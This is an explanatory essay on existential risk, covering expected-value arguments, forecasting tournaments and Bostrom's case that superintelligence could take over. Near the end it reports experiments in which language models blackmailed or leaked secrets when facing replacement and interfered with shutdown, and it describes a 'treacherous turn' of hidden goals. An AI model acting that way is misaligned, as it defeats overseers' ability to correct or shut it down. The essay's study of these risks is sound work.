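| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. Each can expect a long and happy life if they survive. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

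The risk would have to fall to roughly one in ten million a century to get back to a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural hazards alone carry a risk of one in 10,000 over the next century. Even if people stopped endangering themselves, their future would be about a thousand times too short unless they also learned to protect themselves from nature.

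Thorstad doubts the reasons people give for expecting such a fall. Ord, for example, hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could give them at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.

He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In the model, societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose as they grow richer, so they should spend more on safety. But the model assumes that the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists fear technology, and that societies divide their resources optimally. Settling other planets would help against asteroids but would offer little protection, at least at first, against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

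Thorstad explicitly leaves out the argument that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of an agent able to manage the risks. This is a large omission, since help from superintelligent AI is one of Bostrom's main reasons for expecting a mature civilisation to be safe.

Thorstad's models show that a high risk today is not enough to make prevention astronomically valuable. Those who claim such value also need a forecast about later centuries, but they do not have to be confident in it. If there is only a 1% chance that the risk will drop to one in ten million per century after this one, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth would still be worth about 2,000 centuries in expectation.

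### Tiny chances of vast value

The same reasoning applies to any probability, however small, and not just to ordinary ones like 1%. On Bostrom's larger figures, cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would be better than saving a billion lives for certain. He says only that "one might consequently argue" this. Many people would take this conclusion as a sign that something is wrong with the argument.

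Philosophers call the problem fanaticism. An old illustration is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is £2 if the first head comes on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds £1 to the expected prize (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected prize is infinite. Someone who cared only about expected value would pay any amount to play, even though half of all games pay just £2.

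One remedy is to set an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author examine this idea in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that value levels off.

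However, this remedy has unwelcome consequences. If total value has a ceiling, the worth of a good deed today depends on how much good already exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. It is also hard to believe that suffering has a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If it has none, tiny probabilities could again decide the matter, this time in favour of extinction. MacAskill and his co-author calculate that, with a low ceiling on good and none on suffering, human survival would be bad on balance if the chance of the reachable universe being filled with misery were more than about one in 10²².

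I see no satisfactory solution here, and neither side has one to offer.

However, the objection applies only to actions with a minute chance of making any difference. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%. If a treaty could lower that by one percentage point, even someone unwilling to act on tiny probabilities could support it.

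### Is survival enough?

MacAskill is a leading defender of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. But he and his co-author object to maxipok because they think it ignores ways to improve the future other than preventing catastrophe.

They split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, it gains

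(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The part before the plus sign comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the rest comes from making the surviving world better. Maxipok covers only the first part.

In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 and authoritarian rule subtracts 5, yet the world government is still the right choice under Maxipok.

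Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that good enough civilisations will tend to approach the best course over time. MacAskill and his co-author doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, and rival groups with different values might divide up space. They also think that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself exactly and check the copies against the original. They consider it at least as likely that some values or institutions will become permanent this century as that humanity will die out.

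In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argued that even a future of abundance could fall far short of the best one. If so, Bostrom's totals show what survivors could achieve but are a poor guide to what they probably will.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, once broadly accepted maxipok but objects that MacAskill and his co-author attack a much stricter version of it. The commenter is not sure of ever having been willing to endorse that version, and finds it unclear whether Bostrom would have. The commenter adds that showing that better actions exist is not enough, since people need practical guidance for finding them. This seems fair, since Bostrom did call maxipok a rule of thumb, and nobody facing a real decision would know that a world government was going to make all later history exactly 5% worse. But the example does show that a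 gain in safety may not be worth what is lost to get it, even for someone who cares only about the long run.

### People who may never exist

All these calculations count people who will never exist if humanity dies out. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often those alive now. On this view, the 10¹⁶ missing lives are not a loss to anyone, because never being born deprives nobody of anything. The public seems undecided. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world becomes better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

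The strict person-affecting view has a serious difficulty, which Parfit made famous. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are born. If one generation uses up the world's resources, its descendants may be poor, but they would not have existed under a more careful policy. As long as their lives are worth living, the view implies that the waste was not worse for them. Most people find that hard to accept, but they can reject the strict view without accepting Bostrom's position that creating a happy life is as valuable as saving one.

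Extinction still matters a great deal on the person-affecting view, because it would kill eight billion people. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. But on this view, extinction is not much worse than a war that kills 99% of people. Bostrom himself adopted this narrower standpoint in 2026, when he weighed up superintelligence from the point of view of people alive now.

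### Reasons that need no astronomical numbers

Bostrom argued in 2013 that many other moral outlooks support preventing extinction. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes science, the arts, the search for a more just society and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Extinction would leave that project unfinished. One might also think that each generation holds civilisation in trust for the next, or that God would object to the destruction of his creation. And if a large genocide is no less wrong than a small one, killing everybody is presumably wrong too.

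These are good reasons to think extinction especially bad, but they do not establish maxipok, because a trustee has other duties too. Bostrom grants that moral theories may differ widely about how much priority prevention deserves. He cites the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity ends, as long as it is not too soon.

Bostrom also appeals to democracy, assuming that most people would favour prevention after reasonable deliberation. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about this. About two-thirds of its American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The typical American participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on preventing it, and guessed that the world now spends 2%. Yet when the Americans ranked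 eight social problems, they placed extinction behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and his colleagues then gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with examples of unlikely disasters that deserve attention because so many people would die. The training did not change their priorities. A short lesson is hardly reasonable deliberation in Bostrom's sense, but so far the evidence supports the claim that people want more prevention, not that they would make it their top priority.

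The setback Rees fears would fall on people already alive and on their children, so his case does not depend on any of the large numbers. A disaster that killed one person in ten would kill 800 million, and even a 1% chance of it amounts to eight million expected deaths. One can think that worth preventing without settling whether possible people count or how long humanity will last. Thorstad's objection does not apply to this argument, and he accepts that benefits to the living may justify some work on existential risk.

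Rees and Bostrom can still recommend different things. Bostrom worried in 2013 that research money might go mainly to global catastrophes that carry little or no existential risk. Suppose a government can afford either a health programme that lowers the chance of a pandemic killing a billion people by one percentage point, or a safety programme that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 points. If we count only people alive now, the health programme saves ten million lives in expectation and the safety programme saves 800,000. If we use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the safety programme saves a trillion. But if Thorstad's constant risk of 20% a century is right, and each century holds about eight billion lives, it saves only four million, and the health programme is again the better choice.

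## Where do the probabilities come from, and can they be trusted?

Comparing a health programme with a safety programme requires probabilities as well as values. For natural disasters, humanity's long survival sets an upper limit on the risk. Nothing similar exists for dangerous technologies, so the best-known figures are judgements by individuals or groups, and these are not all estimates of the same thing.

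### Four well-known figures

In 2002 Bostrom described two ways of estimating the danger. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability, and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. This takes a lot of guesswork, for example about how much harder it is to build a defence against tiny self-copying robots than to build the robots.

The indirect way starts from general facts, such as the absence of any sign of other civilisations. At least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that we could detect must be extremely improbable. If that step is in our past (the origin of life is one candidate), we can infer little about our prospects from the absence of other civilisations. If it is still ahead, perhaps almost every civilisation that reaches a certain level of technology destroys itself. Bostrom thought the evidence was consistent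 with a step in the past. Finding life that had evolved independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would make it less likely that the improbable step came early.

He also warned of a "good-story bias". Films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly with no hero to prevent it, so people may underestimate the risk of less dramatic kinds of extinction. After weighing these considerations, he wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion, and gave no calculation deriving the number from his arguments and no date by which the disaster would happen.

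Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that he thought our present civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the century. This was also a personal judgement, made after surveying many dangers. His estimate covers a broader event than Bostrom's, since a civilisation can collapse without ending humanity's future. Rees has bet money only on a much narrower forecast about a biological disaster, against the psychologist Steven Pinker.

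In July 2008, people at the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. The median estimates for particular causes included the following.

| Cause, before 2100 | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
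|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| An engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| A natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants' median estimates were 5% for AI killing a billion people and 5% for AI killing everyone, so they apparently thought that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest. They thought a natural pandemic was as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but a hundred times less likely to cause human extinction.

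Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to take the results too seriously. They had left out people who gave no answer, some of whom may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophe presumably also worry about it more than most. Bostrom still cited the 19% in 2013, with a warning that the group might not be representative. He also gave a figure of 9.5% per century, which he had calculated from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. The review's economists had assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction to decide how much weight to give future benefits, not to estimate the risk.

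The most quoted figure comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord puts AI at one in ten, engineered pandemics at one in 30 and nuclear war at one in 1,000. These are his own judgements, and he writes that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
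|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | 2100 | At least 50% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction | 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | A hundred years | About 17% |

The figures conflict less than they seem. A constant risk of one in six per century adds up to 25% in about 160 years, so Ord and Bostrom could both be right. Ord also counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers, while the conference question was only about extinction. Writers often blur such differences. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a blog post about a later set of forecasts, gives Ord's figure as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100 and compares it directly with estimates of extinction alone. Because Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom were colleagues at the Oxford institute, the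 closeness of 17% and 19% only weakly confirms either figure.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Experts have calculated that some other dangers are almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

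P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the report, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if the flaw exists. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

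A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate for the report. Journals retract only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model gives an estimated rate of between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and his co-authors divide the possible errors into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a slip. Slips are common. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Bostrom's slip in his calculation about future lives is another example.

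Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake in an ordinary estimate could equally well mean that the true risk is lower, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. To show that a risk is small even though any argument may be flawed, they suggest looking for a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, the risk that comes from error would then drop to one in a billion.

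Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from particle accelerators at no more than one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a smaller figure from a talk at the Oxford institute, where the physicist Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one can be anywhere near that confident that the physics contains no mistake, so the figure is no more reassuring in practice than 10⁻²⁰ would be.

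The weakest input to the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The evidence doesn't establish that this chance is one in 1,000. If it is one in a million, the total in the example is only two in a billion, which is hardly more alarming than the original report. The formula is a good reason to distrust very small estimates, but it can't produce better ones.

Allowing for error in this way also makes little difference to large estimates. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are roughly that large, and their problem is that they aren't based on a detailed calculation.

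### Experts and superforecasters

The most thorough attempt to get better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both in teams. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

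Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for existential risk because feedback comes too slowly. The organisers therefore rewarded persuasive explanations, accurate forecasts on shorter-run questions, and correct guesses about other participants' predictions. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, relies on the idea that the best way to guess careful people's answers is to look for the truth oneself.

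The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the headline results. The table adds the medians for AI and nuclear war, for which the experts are specialists in the subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
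| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

For engineered pathogens, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of extinction. The main tournament had no question on extinction by pathogens. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the tournament's funders were concerned about information hazards, the risk that discussion itself might spread dangerous knowledge. The main subjects were AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but not nanotechnology weapons, which had tied with AI for first place in 2008.

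Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of argument, neither side had moved the other much. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when events will not soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how much long-run danger others would see.

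Other results also suggest that people's general outlook strongly influenced their estimates. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war, although these dangers depend on different facts. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions.

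The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In the Institute's survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about one in 15 million when it asked for odds. One of the Institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were less affected by wording, since they knew the subject or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could distort the tournament's results.

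### The first scores

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

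Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

The two groups did about equally well over the whole set of questions, so the results don't show that the experts were closer to the truth about extinction. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, although combining their answers improved accuracy considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views about the risks of this century.

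A mathematics result is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but extinction also requires that people fail to control it and that it then kills almost everyone. The superforecasters doubted these later steps. When the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, would exist by 2070, their median for extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. That was still a third of the experts' figure, which didn't assume this. Faster progress is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did in 2022, and perhaps to worry more, since there will be less time to prepare. How much more depends on how likely the later steps are, which the two groups failed to settle.

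### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They say a government that restricts what people may do must justify it, and that a forecaster's hunch is a weak justification. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by combining the record of thousands of smaller impacts with physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases (a reference class) and no accepted theory from which to deduce a probability. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in judging whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine.

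The remaining possible reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little we can learn from a record about rare events. In it, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that they report 1% for anything less likely than that, even an event with a one in a million chance.

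The second forecaster exaggerates some dangers ten-thousandfold, but this affects only one event in a hundred, and even there it worsens the score only a little. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, the average loss is on the order of one ten-thousandth of a point, which is easily lost in random variation. A 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead would require around a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure.

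They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and a high estimate can show that someone belongs to the group working on AI safety. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Officials may not read the numbers as intended. When Lina Khan was head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, she gave an estimate of 15% and called herself an optimist.

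The argument about track records is convincing, but it doesn't establish that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if such risks are so hard to estimate, but the essay defers the answer to a later one. The 2025 scoring also undercuts their advice to prefer forecasting specialists to AI experts, if one must trust anybody, since the superforecasters had no clear advantage overall and were further off on AI.

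*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the demand for well-founded probabilities with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to rely on. Decision-makers often have only rough and contested estimates, and doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers suspected a particular fault and could examine damaged seals from earlier flights. The essay also sets aside the worry about tiny chances of vast harm, arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who dispute those claims.

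A decision may not require a precise number, however. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected three million or so lives by the superforecasters' median estimate and 24 million by the experts'. If the programme is cheap, it is worth funding on either estimate. But if the only way to get the same reduction were a long halt to research that delayed new medicines and led to ten million deaths, the choice would depend on which estimate was right.

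Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also see a use for forecasts of nearer, more measurable events, such as the effects of AI on jobs. The tournament's participants agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave the largest share to AI.

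## How could artificial intelligence destroy humanity's future?

In the 2002 paper that introduced the concept of existential risk, Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The cause is a mistake by its designers, not malice. They wanted it to solve problems as a way of helping people, but they accidentally made the solution its highest goal, and building a bigger calculator serves that goal better than keeping the person alive.

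Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, behind nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He gave it one paragraph, but twelve years later he published a book about it. Ord has since rated AI a much greater danger than any other.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

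Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, replaced the story of one unlucky mistake with a general argument. It has roughly five premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and probably will if research continues.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence will usually find it useful to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged, improve its own abilities and acquire resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
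4. One system could pull ahead so quickly that nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.
5. A system whose goals conflict with ours may behave well for as long as it is too weak to get its way. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops a treacherous turn.

If all five are true, a superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals would probably use up things that people need to live, and tests beforehand might not reveal the danger. Bostrom compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves, though we have one advantage in that we act first.

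*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an online map of the argument, gives its conclusion as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is weaker than predicting that catastrophe will happen. "Default" here means the outcome if nobody finds a way to control the machine, and Bostrom spends much of the book looking for one.

Only the premise about a decisive lead depends on a sudden takeoff, in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months. The claims about goals don't depend on speed. A weak system could hide its aims during a slow rise, although people would have more chances to catch it and learn from the experience. Bostrom thought that a rise over decades would probably leave several competing powers in place. Even then, humanity could lose control by handing over one job after another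 to systems with slightly wrong goals until it could no longer take the jobs back, so an objection to a sudden takeoff doesn't rule out this slower route.

### Is superintelligence possible?

Tegmark argues in *Life 3.0* (2017) that superintelligence is possible. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and argues that it does not depend on what the thinker is made of. Anything with many stable states can store information, and enough copies of one simple switching element, connected in the right way, can carry out any computation. Tegmark compares computation to a wave, which crosses the sea while the water mostly bobs up and down. The title refers to the third of three stages of life. Bacteria get their bodies and behaviour from evolution, people can learn new behaviour but can barely redesign their bodies, and Life 3.0 could redesign both.

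Tegmark argues that the human brain shows a physical system can be as intelligent as a person, and that there is no reason to think evolution reached the maximum possible intelligence. Even if he is right, this does not show whether or when people will build such a system.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can simply increase. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to having a body, living among other people and knowing a great deal about everyday life. This is a good objection to ranking mice, people and machines on a single scale, but it matters less to Bostrom's argument, because a machine would not have to surpass people at everything to be dangerous. Superhuman skill at research, planning and breaking into computers might be enough.

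Progress in those areas has been rapid. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. They add that today's systems still fail at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They also say that machines may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

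### Does intelligence bring a will to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire for power. He says people have both because they evolved by competing with one another, but nobody needs to build that rivalry into a machine. Pinker comes close to accepting the orthogonality thesis, since he, like Bostrom, treats intelligence and goals as separate, but the two disagree about what follows.

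Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that a machine with no instinct for power would still have reason to seek it if power helped with whatever the machine was doing. Tegmark says the danger is competence, not malice. He gives the example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but drowns an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam.

Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to see what its owner meant by a request. Bostrom answers that a machine may understand what its owner meant and not care. Suppose a machine's final goal is to please its sponsor, and it finds it can do this most fully by altering the sponsor's brain. Bostrom grants that the sponsor might not have wanted to become "a grinning idiot", but the machine would alter the brain anyway, because its goal is the sponsor's pleasure, not the sponsor's considered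 wishes.

Pinker's objection has become stronger in one respect. Developers now train AI systems on human writing and on people's judgements of their answers, rather than giving them a final goal and leaving them to work out the consequences. These systems usually interpret requests as people ordinarily mean them, so the solar-system calculator is a poor picture of current AI. The problem now is whether training produces the goals that developers intended or only behaviour that people rated highly.

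The instrumental convergence thesis also has a gap. It shows that resources would be useful to a system, but not that the system will pursue them regardless of the consequences. That depends on how far ahead it plans and whether it keeps trying for slightly better results after it has done what it was asked to do.

Experiments in 2025 gave the thesis some support. Researchers at Anthropic placed 16 leading language models from several companies in a simulated firm, with access to its email. When a model learned that its managers planned to replace it, or that the firm's plans conflicted with its assigned goal, it sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. Models from every company did this in at least some cases. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. In tests by Palisade Research, some models interfered with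 a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a set of problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained this, while Palisade found that some models interfered even when explicitly told not to. The simplest explanation for both sets of results is that the models were trying to finish a task, which is the mechanism Bostrom describes, on a very small scale.

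### The Munk debate

In June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion in Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it. A week earlier, Taylor (2023) had reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun called such a threat "preposterously ridiculous".

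Like Pinker, LeCun thinks the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals. He expects engineers to give machines objectives that include limits on what they may do, and to improve those limits over time, as engineers did with jet aircraft. Mitchell argued that the stories of extinction were speculation with little evidence. Tegmark and Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to build reliable limits into a machine more capable than its makers, and that some people would misuse such a machine even if its makers could control it.

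Early jets crashed, investigators studied the wreckage, and the next models were safer. AI could be made safer in the same way if its first serious failures are small enough to survive. LeCun expects that they will be, whereas Bostrom set existential risks apart because the worst failure allows no second attempt.

The two sides were also partly addressing different questions. LeCun was confident that researchers would make a powerful machine safe, but he did not claim that it would be safe whatever its design. Someone could share his confidence and still vote for the motion, because a danger still exists if researchers must work to remove it.

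The forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start and 33% opposed it. Although 92% said they might change their minds, the opponents gained only about four percentage points. They still won, because the debate's rules reward the side that moves more votes. However, the voting system failed at the end, and some people may not have followed up by email. A commenter on the post suspected that the change was within the margin of error.

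### How fast could machines improve themselves?

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the field of existential risk. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced it in 1965, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

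Bostrom expressed the speed of this process as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An intelligence explosion can occur if the system's own contribution to that effort grows faster than its recalcitrance.

Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI probably won't cause the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted. Useful ideas become harder to find, and doubling the number of components on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step can hold up a process even if all the others speed up. More computing power can also improve performance less than one might hope. Computers became exponentially faster over several decades,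 but their strength at chess rose only roughly linearly. Thorstad thinks that such an unusual claim requires strong evidence and that its defenders have offered little.

Economists have since tried to measure how quickly returns diminish. The important quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose that machines do all the research. Better software then lets the same computers run more artificial researchers, so the effort grows in step with the efficiency of the software, S. In this simple model,

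growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until the model predicts infinite efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.6 years |
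| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.8 years |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. They warn that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

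No real system becomes infinitely efficient. With an r of 1.5, the tenth doubling would take about three weeks and the nineteenth less than three days, while a large training run can currently take three months or more. Ord makes the more general point that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time between one generation of AI and the next falls rapidly towards zero. He concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also describes a neglected middle possibility, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

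Ord's result does not rule out progress ten times as fast as today's, which society could struggle to keep up with even if the curve never became vertical.

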